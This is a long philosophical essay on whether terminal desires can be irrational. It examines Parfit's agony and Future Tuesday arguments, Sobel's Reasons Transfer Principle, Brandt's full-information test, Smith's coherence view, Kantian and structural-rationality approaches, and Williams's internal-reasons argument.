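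Parfit thinks that pain is bad because the person who feels it dislikes the sensation. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, quotes him as denying that a sensation is bad because of its felt quality alone. If the person stopped disliking it, her state would no longer be bad, and Parfit thinks that she had no reason to dislike it to begin with, just as people have no reason to dislike squeaking chalk. So the man's reason to avoid the operation on Tuesday depends on his hating it when it happens. This makes the rationalist view easier to accept, since it doesn't ask him to care about something that will never matter to him. But it also means that the reason depends on one of his own attitudes, as a Humean would expect.

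### The agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit gives a more general argument that doesn't mention Tuesdays. Sobel discusses it as it appeared in a 2009 draft. The argument is against subjectivism, which Sobel usually describes as the view that a person's reasons depend on what she happens to care about, or would care about after deliberating well. Parfit imagines that he knows some future event will cause him a period of agony and that, even after ideal deliberation, he has no desire to avoid it. He argues that we all have reasons now to avoid future agony, but subjective theories imply that he has no such reason in this case, so these theories are false.

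Parfit considers two objections. The first is that the case is impossible, because a state wouldn't be agony unless the person in it strongly wanted it to stop. Parfit replies that the person must have this desire only during the agony, and could have no desire beforehand to avoid it. The second is that the person's later desire to escape the agony gives him a reason now. Parfit replies that the subjectivists he has in mind can't say this, because on their theories only present desires give reasons.

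Because the argument doesn't depend on an arbitrary line, it also applies to someone who is indifferent to all his future agony. But its conclusion is about reasons, and by itself it doesn't show that anyone is irrational. Sobel thinks the argument has an advantage over the older objection that subjectivists can't explain why everyone has reason to be moral. Many subjectivists accept that morality gives reasons only to people with certain concerns. It would be much harder to accept that one's own agony gives reasons only to people with certain concerns.

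*Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, describes the argument as persuasive but more ambitious than necessary. Nihilists, who think that there are no reasons of any kind, also deny that we have reason to avoid agony, so the argument seems to target them too. The post recommends focusing on what subjectivism tells people to do, and begins with a man who is wondering whether to torture a puppy. We can apply this suggestion to Parfit's earlier example. If only the man's present desires matter, he has most reason to choose agony on Tuesday to spare himself a mild pain on Wednesday. This is harder to accept than the claim that he has no reason to avoid the agony.

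### Sobel's reply

Sobel agrees that everyone has reasons to avoid future agony, and argues that subjectivists can say so too. He begins with Parfit's claim that disliking a sensation is not a kind of desire. Parfit points out that we can dislike only sensations we are having now, while we can want things in the future, and that desires, unlike dislikes, can be fulfilled. Sobel replies that these points at most distinguish disliking a sensation from wanting not to be in a state one dislikes, and leave open whether disliking is some other kind of desire. It is hard to see what could determine which of two tastes a person likes more, except which one she would rather experience for how it feels. Subjectivists can also explain why likings matter so much. They often give special authority to attitudes that are well informed about their objects, and a person is unusually well informed about a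 sensation she is having.

The same dispute arises over reasons of mere taste, such as a reason to choose one flavor of ice cream over another. Parfit and T. M. Scanlon explain these reasons in terms of pleasure and pain instead of desire. In *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel (2005) criticized both accounts and concluded that the desire-based explanation did not yet have a plausible rival.

The harder problem for subjectivists is that the agony lies in the future. Sobel thinks a vivid and accurate impression of what it will be like would move most people who are now indifferent to it. But he grants, following the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that it might not move everyone. He therefore adds the Reasons Transfer Principle to the subjectivist's account of good deliberation. Under this principle, if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help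 make that possible. On Tuesday the man will have a reason to escape the pain, because he will hate it, so he already has a reason to book the operation for Wednesday.

Parfit had rejected a similar proposal by Michael Smith, who argued that people indifferent to future Tuesdays draw arbitrary distinctions and have less coherent desires. According to Parfit, we can call the distinction arbitrary only if we claim that an ordeal's being less painful gives us a reason to care less about it and its falling on a Tuesday does not. These are claims about object-given reasons, and he thinks subjectivists can't make them. Sobel answers that his own principle takes no position on what is worth caring about. It guides a person only if she cares, or will care, about something, and it applies whatever that thing is. He compares it with the requirement that preferences be transitive, which also restricts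 the preferences a person can end up with but which everyone thinks is compatible with subjectivism.

Sobel admits that he offers little support for the principle beyond its intuitive appeal. Thomas Nagel's work suggests one objection. If I must take account of my future self's concerns even when I don't share them now, why not also those of other people? Sobel replies that a person lasts through time, so her later concerns are her own in a way that her neighbors' are not. Another objection is that past desires would then count too. A child may want to drive a fire truck when he is fifty, but this doesn't seem to give him a reason to drive one if he has lost interest by then. Sobel answers that only the reasons a person will later have transfer back to the present, so if the man has no reason to drive the truck at fifty, there is nothing to transfer. He concedes that cases in which someone's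 present values oppose her future ones need more discussion, such as that of a decent person who knows she will become vicious and want to torture people.

This seems to me a good reply to the agony argument. On Parfit's own account, nobody is in agony without intensely disliking it, so there will always be a later dislike that can provide the present reason. But many Humeans can't accept this reply. Maslen defined Humeanism as the view that only current desires give reasons, and on that definition Sobel's principle is false. The principle also implies that a person who is unmoved by what she will later hate is deliberating badly, whatever else she wants, so a Humean who accepts it comes close to admitting that one pattern of concern is irrational in itself.

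If Parfit insists on calling the new view objectivist, Sobel thinks subjectivists should accept the label, because all our reasons would still ultimately come from attitudes that we have no reason to have. Sobel also argues that Parfit defines subjectivism too narrowly. Parfit's definition excludes even a theory on which only desires ultimately provide reasons, if that theory gives future desires the same weight as present ones.

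Sobel's principle doesn't help with Within-a-Mile Altruism, because it requires a person to take account of her own later concerns, not the concerns of people who live more than a mile away. Parfit can still criticize the man for drawing an arbitrary line, which a subjectivist who relies on Sobel's principle can't do. But it is less clear that anything in this case is irrational, since Parfit allows that someone could be indifferent to all strangers without being irrational.

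### From agony to other terminal desires

To use the Tuesday example against the Humean view, a rationalist has to claim that if a person will hate something, that gives her a reason to want to avoid it, even if avoiding it would serve none of her present desires. Since Sobel can say this too, the rationalist must add that she has this reason because agony is bad for her, and not just because she will later want it to stop. The rationalist must also claim that a person who knows all this and remains unmoved is irrational, whereas Hubin would prefer to say she is only mistaken. The example gives us a strong intuition that something is wrong with the man, but it can't show which of these explanations is correct.

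Parfit's argument also cannot show that a desire is irrational just because it is pointless. He is quite lenient about particular desires, although his claim that it is irrational to want what is in no respect worth wanting might seem to imply that the woman who wants to turn on faucets for its own sake is irrational. Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket because he likes the idea. Parfit calls this an excellent whim, and adds that wanting parsley in the sea would be a poor one. He also thinks that people who feel an urge to jump off a precipice may want to soar through the air, which is worth wanting, and that the urge may be irrational only if they have no such wish.

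By these standards, the woman might have nothing worse than a poor whim, or even a good one if the idea of turning on faucets appeals to her. The man in Parfit's example goes wrong by ignoring agony he will suffer. She isn't ignoring anything like that, so a rationalist who thinks her desire is irrational needs a separate argument that its pointlessness is enough to make it so.

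## Criticism by full information and by coherence

Parfit's argument relies on claims about what is worth wanting, which Humeans reject. Some philosophers think we can criticize a terminal desire without such claims, by asking whether it would survive full exposure to the facts, or how well it fits with everything else the person wants. If either approach worked, it might explain what is wrong with the man who ignores Tuesdays, and perhaps with the woman who wants to turn on faucets for its own sake.

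### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

A desire can't be true or false, but learning facts can strengthen it, weaken it or remove it. Richard Brandt built a theory on this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He proposed to criticize a desire by working out what would become of it if evidence and logic influenced it as much as they could. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, describes the process, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, although it is not the method of any actual school of therapy. It goes roughly like this:

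1. Pick out something the person wants for its own sake. Her desire is of this type if it would persist when she put all thoughts about probable consequences out of her mind.
2. Collect the relevant information. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt allows whatever the science of the person's day accepts, factual claims that rest on publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. An item is relevant if it would have a specific effect on her desires.
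3. Have her represent this information to herself repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at an appropriate time.
4. Keep out other influences, such as evaluative language, another person's prestige, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states like relaxation.
5. See what happens to the desire. If it would disappear, it is irrational. If it would survive, or if the process would create it, it is rational.

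The definition concerns what would happen if someone went through the process, so nobody actually has to. Hubin's example is the desire to have children, which would be irrational if repeated, vivid thoughts of dirty diapers, sleepless nights and endless squabbles would extinguish it. He adds that there may be considerations on the other side.

Brandt excluded evaluative language because he wanted to use the results to replace it. He thought philosophers could say whatever they need to say with the word "good" by talking about what it is rational to desire. For this to work, the process can't rely on the assumption that some desires are better than others.

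Several other philosophers have defined a person's good in terms of what she would want with full information. Loeb (1995) quotes Peter Railton's version, which defines someone's good as what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without mistakes. Brandt requires only established facts. Murphy points out that Railton, unlike Brandt, appeals to what the informed person would want himself to want. This difference matters for the main objection to Brandt.

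### Whether a desire would perish and whether it should

Hubin argues that a desire might disappear under this treatment for reasons that don't count against it. Suppose you want to spend your life with someone, but would stop wanting to if you knew every thought that person had ever had. You will never know all those thoughts, so it is hard to see why the fact that they would change your mind gives you a reason to leave. Or suppose someone wants tripe for dinner, but would lose his appetite if he kept vividly in mind where tripe comes from. He can still sensibly eat it. Full awareness of the facts might even trigger an odd electrical state in the brain that left a person unable to want anything. Hubin concludes that what matters is whether a desire should disappear in light of the facts, not whether it would.

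He makes the same point about desires that the process would create. Facts about tripe might give the diner a positive aversion to it, but an aversion he never acquires gives him no reason to leave the tripe uneaten.

Railton's version handles the case of the lover well. A person who knew her partner's every thought might be unable to live with him, yet want her actual, ignorant self to stay, since that self will never have to live with the knowledge. But the informed adviser creates other problems. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, points out that choices such as the one between a secular and a religious life would turn us into different people, with different loves, hates and pleasures. It is hard to see how anyone could compare those lives from a single point of view. As Norlin (1995) reports in a review of the paper, Rosati also argues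 that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. If full information changed the adviser enough, her advice might not connect with what the actual person cares about.

Hubin's alternative also needs an account of why a desire should perish. The investor's desire to buy Megamotors should perish because the stock won't make her any money. A terminal desire can't fail in this way, so Hubin can appeal only to its effects to explain why it should perish. A rationalist can accept Hubin's objection to Brandt and add that a terminal desire should also perish when its object isn't worth wanting. But Brandt designed his procedure to avoid that sort of judgment.

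In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper compares Brandt with John Stuart Mill. Mill held that we can identify the higher pleasures by what most well-informed people choose. This could mean that their choosing a pleasure makes it higher, or that their experience lets them recognize that it already was. Piper reads Mill as taking the second view about pleasures, and Brandt as taking the equivalent of the first about desires. On Brandt's account, surviving the process makes a desire rational, whatever the desire is for.

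Piper also argues that Brandt's account of relevance is circular. On that account, information is relevant to a desire only if it would affect the desire. Suppose a man wants to drink himself into oblivion, and nothing he reads in medical journals about his liver changes that desire. Then the medical facts are irrelevant to his desire, the desire counts as rational, and we can't object that he is ignoring relevant information.

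Brandt accepted a similar result. He wrote that some desires may resist all such treatment because people learned them so firmly when they were young, and he said of these desires, "By my definition these qualify as rational." Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, because it means that a man's desire to drink can be rational even though it has cost him his family, friends and job. Sennett suggests that we could instead call a desire rational only if the process would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if the process would have no effect. The drinker's desire would then count as neither rational nor irrational, but a critic of drinking presumably wants to say something stronger.

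The test might also condemn too many desires. Conditioning helps to explain why people like Christmas carols and feel affection for their mothers, and these attitudes could conceivably fade if people kept reminding themselves of this. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the process would actually weaken it. Piper replies that what would actually happen is still hypothetical, so Brandt has not distinguished desires that would fade from those that merely could. That doesn't seem to follow, since we can imagine a dropped iron bar shattering, but a dropped wine glass really would shatter. Piper is right, however, that Brandt can't know in advance which desires would fade.

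Brandt relied on evidence that therapy can change what people want, but Sennett points out that many of the therapies Brandt had in mind combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, so the facts alone may not have produced the change. Drugs and conditioning also change both desires and beliefs. In the case of beliefs, we have independent grounds for thinking that they ought to respond to evidence and that a drug interferes with this. Sennett sees no comparable ground for thinking that vivid facts correct a desire, rather than interfere with it, when they remove it.

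Brandt gave two reasons to care about having rational desires in his sense. People feel a kind of discomfort when they realize that their desires would not survive knowledge of the facts, and such desires tend to make them less happy. But Hubin quotes Brandt's admission that "if you are uninterested in happiness or avoiding dissonance, the 'argument' doesn't work". A Humean can agree with all of this, since it makes the reason to get rid of a desire depend on what else the person wants.

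On Brandt's view, the man who ignores Tuesdays is rational to be indifferent to next Tuesday's operation if he would stay indifferent after repeatedly and vividly imagining it. This conclusion depends on the premise that a desire needs only to survive this kind of attention to the facts to be rational.

On Brandt's view, whether the woman at the faucet has a rational desire also depends on whether the desire would survive reminders of the facts. Brandt lists several faulty ways people acquire desires, and hers might fade if she kept reminding herself that turning on a faucet isn't the same as having a drink. But if she learned the desire so firmly that no reminder can shift it, it is as rational as any other.

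### Smith on unity and convergence

Michael Smith agrees with Brandt that we should ask what a person would want under better conditions, but his conditions require more than information. Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, explains that Smith starts from Bernard Williams's account of sound deliberation, which corrects ignorance of relevant facts. Smith drops Williams's requirement that people vividly imagine what they want, and adds that their attitudes must be unified and coherent. A terminal desire is then open to criticism if the person would lose it in making her desires as a whole more unified and easier to justify.

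Suppose a woman wants to visit her mother, her brother or an old friend whenever one of them is ill. A general concern for people close to her would make sense of each of these desires, and if she lacked it, acquiring it would make her desires more unified. Suppose also that she has no wish to visit her sister when her sister is ill, though she can find no relevant difference between her sister and the others. Her indifference then looks like an anomaly, much as a single odd measurement looks suspicious to a scientist whose theory fits all the rest.

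This lets Smith criticize the desire of the woman at the faucet, which fits with nothing else she wants. But a passion for collecting bottle tops or a hockey fan's loyalty to his team may be just as isolated. Dropping any isolated desire makes the remaining set more unified, yet few of us think that people ought to give up their harmless enthusiasms. Smith could reply that a general wish to enjoy life supports most of these enthusiasms, but it would also support the woman's desire if she enjoys turning on faucets. If she doesn't, the desire's poor fit with her others counts against it, though it's unclear how much.

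The man who ignores Tuesdays is a better case for Smith, because he already has a general concern about his future pain, with Tuesdays as the one exception. Parfit replied that nobody can call this exception arbitrary without relying on claims about object-given reasons. An exception is not in itself a fault. For example, a woman may hate being woken at night except by her own child. Smith can answer that other things she wants, such as looking after her child, explain her exception, whereas nothing else the man wants explains his.

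However, this answer makes the man's irrationality depend on how isolated his attitude is. Suppose he also doesn't care in advance about his meals, his reputation or his friends' company on Tuesdays. His desires are then more unified, because his indifference to pain is part of a general indifference to future Tuesdays, but his choice of the agonizing operation seems no more sensible. He could also achieve unity by ceasing to care about future pain on any day. Smith needs a further reason to think a fully rational person would remove the exception and keep the general concern.

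Smith's claim that fully rational people would converge on the same desires would supply one. Lillehammer explains that everyone who deliberates in Smith's way uses the same procedure and knows all the relevant facts, so they can end up wanting different things only if they started with different attitudes. Smith therefore has to hold that these initial attitudes make no difference to the outcome, at least where he thinks everyone has the same reasons. This is easy to doubt, since people who start out caring mostly about honor and people who start out caring mostly about comfort could each make their desires more unified without coming any closer to wanting the same things. Christine Korsgaard has argued that they would converge anyway if the standards of good deliberation were demanding enough. Lillehammer observes that a person's reasons would then no longer depend in any interesting way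 on her present desires.

Lillehammer also asks where standards of sound deliberation get their authority. If a principle of deliberation is sound just because the person endorses it, then even an unusable principle is sound when someone endorses it. Someone might resolve to act only on false beliefs, but to follow this rule he would need true beliefs about which of his beliefs were false. If the standards instead apply to people whatever they want, then people have an external reason, one that doesn't depend on their desires, to deliberate in certain ways. Lillehammer concludes that anyone who appeals to sound deliberation ends up accepting external reasons.

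Smith could accept this conclusion and keep his test, but the test loses much of its appeal as a cautious alternative to Parfit's view. Someone whose desires are scattered but never conflict can ask why he should want them to be unified. An answer that applied even if he didn't care about unity would be much like Parfit's claim that agony is worth avoiding whether or not we care about it.

Smith's view implies that the man is irrational, because if his desires were fully unified he would care about pain on Tuesdays as he does about pain on other days. This conclusion depends on the premises that unity would remove this exception whatever else he wanted, and that he ought to want what he would want if his desires were unified.

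### Smith's argument about agony

Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, gives another argument, which doesn't depend on treating Tuesdays as an anomaly. He takes something to be desirable if we would want it when fully informed and rational, and he tries to show that everyone who met this condition would want to avoid agony. The argument goes as follows:

1. To be rational is to have and exercise two capacities, the capacity to believe things for reasons and the capacity to realize one's desires.
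2. These capacities can conflict. In wishful thinking, for example, what someone wants leads her to believe something without good reason.
3. A fully rational person has a maximally coherent psychology, so the capacities don't conflict in her. Smith thinks this is possible only if she has certain terminal desires, which take priority over her others. She wants not to interfere with anyone's exercise of these capacities, including her own, now or in the future. She also wants to do what she can to ensure that she and other people have them.
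4. Agony prevents people from exercising these capacities. Smith suggests that this may be what distinguishes it from mere pain.
5. So every fully rational person wants to avoid agony, whether it is present or future.

Parfit had denied that subjectivists could reach this conclusion. He said they judge only how well people deliberate, and people can deliberate perfectly whatever they care about, though perhaps nobody could be an agent without a few particular desires. Smith replies that Parfit confuses what subjectivists assume with what they can derive. They don't assume that anyone ought to want to avoid agony, but they may be able to derive it from an account of coherence that doesn't mention agony.

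Smith doesn't claim to have set out the whole argument, and the third step needs the most support. A person prone to wishful thinking would plausibly be more coherent if she cared about believing things for good reasons. But someone whose desires never tempt him into wishful thinking would seem to have nothing to fix. It is also hard to see why coherence within one person's mind should require her to care about the capacities of strangers, since a stranger's bad reasoning creates no conflict between her own beliefs and desires.

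Even if the argument succeeds, it gives an odd explanation of why agony matters. A fully rational person would want to avoid agony because it threatens her capacity to reason and act, so her desire would be instrumental. An hour under a general anesthetic also stops people from reasoning and acting. According to the argument, then, she would have the same reason to avoid the anesthetic as to avoid an hour of agony, but most of us would choose the anesthetic because agony feels terrible. The argument also doesn't apply to pains that are bad but leave a person able to think and act, so it couldn't explain what was wrong with the man if he chose one of these on Tuesday over a milder one on Wednesday.

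### The Kantian argument from valuing

Kantians reach a similar conclusion about rational agency from a different starting point. Korsgaard finds an argument in Immanuel Kant that begins with what people are committed to when they pursue anything at all. We can put a simple version like this:

1. When you adopt an end, you treat it as worth pursuing.
2. Most ends are not worth pursuing in themselves. They are worth pursuing because someone has rationally chosen them.
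3. So in treating your ends as worthwhile, you treat your capacity for rational choice as the source of their value.
4. So you must value that capacity for its own sake.
5. Other people have the same capacity, so you must value it in them too.

If this is right, some ends are required of everyone. A person who valued something but didn't value rational agency would be inconsistent, and a terminal desire to destroy rational agency would conflict with a commitment that the person couldn't avoid.

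A Humean will reject the first step, because wanting something needn't involve thinking it worthwhile. The woman can want to turn on faucets without thinking it has any value. A Kantian could reply that she then has only an urge and has not adopted an end. Korsgaard would add that people are required to take the means to their ends only if something makes those ends worth pursuing. But Hubin's bettor seems to go wrong in how he bets even if he thinks there is nothing good about winning.

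Parfit would reject the second step. On his view, relief from pain is worth pursuing because of what pain is like, and our choosing it adds nothing to its worth. The fourth step is also doubtful. Something can give other things a status without having that status itself, as a king can make people knights without being a knight. The fifth step needs an argument that I must value rational choice in general, since so far I have relied only on my own.

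On the Kantian view, anyone who values an end must also value the power of rational choice that chose it. The man's other ends therefore commit him to valuing that power, and he is inconsistent if the operation will deprive him of it on Tuesday and he doesn't care. By this argument, his indifference to pain is inconsistent only where the pain threatens that power.

### Whether combinations of desires can be irrational

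Recent work on rationality offers a more modest way to criticize desires, based on how they fit together. A person is structurally irrational when her attitudes fail to cohere, as when she intends to buy groceries, believes she must get on her bike now to do so, and doesn't intend to get on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes this fault as typically lying in a combination of attitudes rather than in any one of them. We can typically detect it without knowing the person's circumstances or evidence, agreeing on which of her attitudes is mistaken, or paying much attention to what the attitudes are about. For example, believing something and also believing its opposite is incoherent whatever the subject.

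Philosophers have mostly applied this idea to beliefs and intentions. It fits desires less easily, because it is often reasonable to want incompatible things. Someone with a toothache may want to go to the dentist and also want not to go. Preferences are a clearer case, since they compare one option with another. *The Essence of Structural Irrationality* (Fink 2023) includes circular preferences among the standard examples, alongside contradictory beliefs and failing to intend the means to one's ends.

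It may also be structurally irrational to want something but not want what one believes is a means to it. John Broome and Ralph Wedgwood object to this rule with the example of a person who wants to be rid of his hunger and knows that killing himself would achieve this. Surely rationality doesn't require him to want to kill himself. The rule could survive the example if the required desire can be extremely weak, or if he could satisfy the rule by changing what he wants. Perhaps he should want to have eaten, not just to be free of hunger.

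The distinction also helps critics of the Humean view. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an example from Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983), in which Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes this means using a cleaver. If she doesn't intend to use a cleaver, she is incoherent. Darwall argued that this doesn't show she has any reason to use one, since the requirement is only that her attitudes fit together, and she could also meet it by giving up the murder. So a rationalist can agree with Hubin that something is wrong with people who don't pursue their ends, and still deny that wanting a saucer of mud gives Scarlet any reason to hold one.

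Some philosophers, including Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, think that the two kinds of rationality are more closely related. On one version of this view, a combination of attitudes is structurally irrational when, whatever the person's situation, her reasons can't support all of them. If this applied to circular preferences, a Humean who criticized them would be admitting that there are reasons for preferences. But the grocery example is a problem for this view. If shopping today is optional, each attitude may be acceptable by itself, including not intending to get on the bike, even though the attitudes are incoherent together. If so, Humeans can still criticize incoherent preferences without accepting any reasons for particular ones.

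The man who ignores Tuesdays isn't structurally irrational, at least at any one time, because his preferences are consistent and he acts on them. This conclusion depends on the premise that structural requirements apply regardless of what attitudes are about, and so apply in the same way to an exception for Tuesdays as to an exception for one's own child.

The verdict would change if Parfit's man believed that he had good reason to avoid the operation on Tuesday, but he need not believe this. Broome's principle of enkrasia concerns only what people intend, but it is natural to think that a coherent person would also want to avoid what she believes she has reason to avoid. The woman at the faucet may come to believe that she has no reason at all to turn on faucets. A principle that people should want what they think they have reason to want doesn't rule out her desire, because it doesn't forbid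 wanting other things too. To call her incoherent, we would need the stronger principle that people should not want anything for its own sake that they think they have no reason to want.

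## Internal and external reasons: how far deliberation can change a person's ends

Brandt and Smith both criticized desires that would not survive a better kind of reflection. Bernard Williams, whose account of deliberation Smith revised, instead used deliberation to set a limit on what a person can have reason to do. His claim concerns reasons for action and doesn't mention irrational desires, but it matters for terminal desires. If all of a person's reasons must start from what she already cares about, then so must any reason to give up one of her ends.

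Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, distinguished two interpretations of the statement that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the statement is false if the action would serve nothing in the person's motivational set. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever the person's motives are. Williams argued that only internal reason statements are ever true. He reworded his view several times. *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* (Queloz, 2024) gives the version Williams preferred, from 2001, which says that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a sound deliberative route from her motivational set to her doing it.

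Besides desires and loyalties, the motivational set includes projects and patterns of emotional reaction, and nothing in it has to be selfish. Williams's "only if" states a condition that every reason must meet, so it leaves open whether Hubin is right that every terminal desire provides a reason.

### The glass of petrol

A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the liquid in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. It would be odd to say that he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has. But if he does drink it, his desire and belief explain what he did, just as they would if it were gin. Someone who cared only about explaining behavior might therefore insist that he had a reason.

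Williams rejects this suggestion because he thinks a theory of reasons should also address the person's rationality. He says the man acts rationally relative to his false belief but has no reason to drink. We can say either that the man wants to drink what is in the bottle only because of a false belief, or that he wants to drink gin and wrongly thinks that drinking this will satisfy him. Learning the truth would remove his instrumental desire for what is in the bottle but leave his desire for gin unchanged.

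It follows that people can be wrong about their own reasons. They can also have reasons they don't know about, as the man would if the gin were in an unmarked jug beside him. Williams adds that an unknown fact gives someone a reason only if it is fairly closely connected with what he is doing. Otherwise we would say only that he would have a reason if he knew the fact.

Williams thinks that an unconscious desire gives a person a reason to act only if the action could answer a question about what to do that arises partly from that desire. For example, unconscious guilt might explain why a man keeps washing his hands, but it doesn't give him a reason to wash them, because clean hands won't make up for what he did.

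### Owen Wingrave

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires him to become one too. Owen hates everything about military life, and none of his desires gives him a motive to enlist. Williams imagines the family saying that there is a reason for Owen to enlist. They would not take this back even if they learned that no amount of deliberation from his present motives would lead him to do so, which means they intend it as an external reason statement.

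Most readers sympathize with Owen, so the example makes external reasons look like bullying. Another of Williams's examples, which Brunero describes in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, has the opposite effect. A husband is nasty to his wife and has no motive from which sound deliberation could lead him to treat her better. Williams accepts that this man has no reason to be nicer to her. Many people find that hard to believe, because they think morality gives everyone reasons regardless of what they want.

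Williams also discusses a person who needs medicine but says, consistently and persuasively, that he has no interest in preserving his health. When we tell him he has a reason to take it, we may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well. That is still an internal claim, though an optimistic one. If we drop that assumption but still say he has a reason, we are making an external claim, as the Wingraves do.

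### The argument from explanation

Williams bases his case against external reasons on the connection between having a reason and acting for it. We can set out the argument like this:

1. If something is a reason for action, people could sometimes act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what they did.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what he intentionally does.
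3. An external reason statement is true, if it ever is, whether or not the person has any relevant motive. So its truth alone could not explain anything Owen did, even if he enlisted.
4. Owen's believing the statement could explain why he enlisted. But if he believes that family honor is a reason to enlist, he already has a disposition to act on it, and we could now say truly that he has an internal reason.
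5. Anything distinctive about external reasons must therefore lie in how Owen comes to believe the statement. Moving speeches from his family might give him both the belief and the motive. But people who believe in external reasons need him to acquire the motive by considering the matter correctly.
6. So the external statement must imply that Owen would come to want to enlist if he deliberated rationally, whatever his motives were at the start.
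7. But Owen has no motive from which to reach this conclusion. If he did have one, he would have had an internal reason all along.

Williams concludes that external reason statements are false, or incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

Williams wrote in 1989 that his view, or the way he had expressed it, was easily misunderstood. Philosophers still disagree about how his argument works. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, finds four versions of it in the literature and thinks all of them are weak. They differ partly in how they read the claim that a reason must be able to motivate a person. Nearly everyone accepts the claim if it means that the reason would motivate her if she were ideally rational. But Williams then needs to assume that becoming rational could not give a person a concern she lacks. He can't simply assume this, because his opponents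 think some people are irrational because they lack a concern, such as an aversion to pain. If the claim means that the reason would motivate her after sound deliberation from her present motives, his opponents need not accept it.

The four versions also differ over what belongs in the motivational set. If it contains only desires and similar states, Williams has to claim that a belief can't motivate anyone without the help of an existing desire. This is a causal claim, and as Hume insisted, we learn about causes from experience. Deliberation might also cause a new desire that doesn't derive from any existing one. If the set includes every disposition to act, Williams's claim is hard to refute but almost trivial. Finlay quotes Parfit's remark that believers in external reasons wouldn't mind conceding that, if deliberation led us to a decision, we must have been capable of being led to it.

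Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, raises a similar problem for the claim that it must be possible to act for a reason. If this only requires some possible situation in which the consideration moves the person to act, it excludes almost nothing, because radical brain surgery could give someone an interest in counting blades of grass. We could add that the person must reach the motive by sound deliberation from what she now cares about, but that is the conclusion Williams wanted to prove.

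Finlay reads Williams as claiming that to believe a fact is a reason for someone to act is simply to believe that it explains why she would want to act if she deliberated soundly. The fact that a glass contains gin is a reason for a man to drink from it because it explains why he would want to if he had no false beliefs about its contents. This reading makes sense of the petrol example, where the man's desire to drink can be explained, but only by his mistaken belief that the petrol is gin. It also explains why Williams kept asking his opponents what external reason statements mean.

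Williams held that sound deliberation includes having true beliefs, but not caring about morality or one's future, because everyone who deliberates has an interest in getting the facts right. Finlay connects this answer with people's use of reason statements to influence one another. Telling an amoral person that she is about to drink petrol usually puts pressure on her, while telling her that she would behave well if she cared about morality does not.

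Sobel points out that Williams gives no argument that every rational agent has this interest in the facts, though he demands one from people who claim that every rational agent has an interest in morality. Sobel adds that even if everyone did have an interest in the facts, knowing them wouldn't have to be part of sound deliberation. If all rational agents wanted to look at great paintings, sound deliberation still wouldn't have to take place in front of one. Finlay's reading makes Williams's argument consistent, but it also makes the argument depend entirely on a claim about what the word "reason" means, and opponents can reply that they mean something else by it.

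Brunero discusses a more recent defense of internal reasons by Julia Markovits, who compares reasons for action with reasons for belief. She holds that, apart from what our senses tell us, what we have reason to believe depends on what we already believe and on reasoning well from it, and she concludes that what we have reason to do similarly depends on what we already want. Brunero replies with the example of a doctor who never checks a patient's chart and prescribes a drug to which the patient is severely allergic. Nothing she believes suggests that the drug is dangerous, but it is natural to say that she had reason to believe it was. He also notes that we excuse a doctor who couldn't have known about the danger, but not one who knew about it and didn't care. So even if our reasons for belief do depend on our other beliefs, that may be a poor guide to how reasons for action depend on desires.

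### What deliberation can do to a person's ends

Williams rejected the view that reasoning can only find means to ends that are already fixed, though readers sometimes attribute it to him. He called it the "sub-Humean model" because Hume's own views were more complex. He even denied that discovering a means is, by itself, practical reasoning. When someone concludes that she has reason to take the train because it is the most convenient way to get there, she draws on other things she cares about, such as her time and comfort.

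Suppose a woman who has just retired wants to do something useful, see more of her sister, and learn the cello. Her wish to be useful is vague, so she has to decide what would count as satisfying it. If she decides on teaching adults to read, then being useful will consist in teaching for her. Williams's own example of this kind of deliberation is someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to work out what would make for one.

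She can also pursue her ends one after another, perhaps by living near her sister this year and starting the cello when she returns. If two of them can't be combined, she can ask which matters more to her, and Williams denies that this requires measuring both by a common standard. She can imagine how things would turn out. Vividly imagining herself practicing scales alone every evening might end her wish to play the cello, while imagining a week at her sister's house might make her want a garden. Williams thinks imagination can create new desires as well as remove old ones, and that other people can help a person use it.

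Reflection can therefore change a person's ends more than means-end reasoning can. Someone who reasons only about means can learn that satisfying a terminal desire would frustrate her other desires, or that she can't satisfy it, but the desire stays as it was. On Williams's account, a person may lose a terminal desire once she sees clearly what satisfying it would be like, even if none of her other desires conflicts with it.

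Hubin's question to Brandt comes up again here, because a person can lose a desire even if nothing was wrong with it. Williams is less vulnerable to this question, since he doesn't call a desire irrational whenever imagination would remove it. But he thinks a person can wrongly believe he has reason to promote something because he hasn't imagined it well enough. This is plausible if he would learn something about his end by imagining it, as the cello player would if she had never realized how much time she would spend on scales. It is less plausible if imagining it would only put him off, as thinking about where tripe comes from puts off Hubin's diner.

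Reflection of this kind has no fixed outcome. The retired woman might reasonably end up teaching, or gardening near her sister, and her present motives need not settle which. Bagley, in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, finds in Williams the idea that sound deliberative routes can lead from one person's attitudes to a range of conclusions that weigh the same considerations differently. There may therefore be a definite range of conclusions she could reach, even if it is indefinite which one she would reach. Williams's condition requires only that a sound route exists, so he does not need Smith's claim that fully rational people would converge on the same desires.

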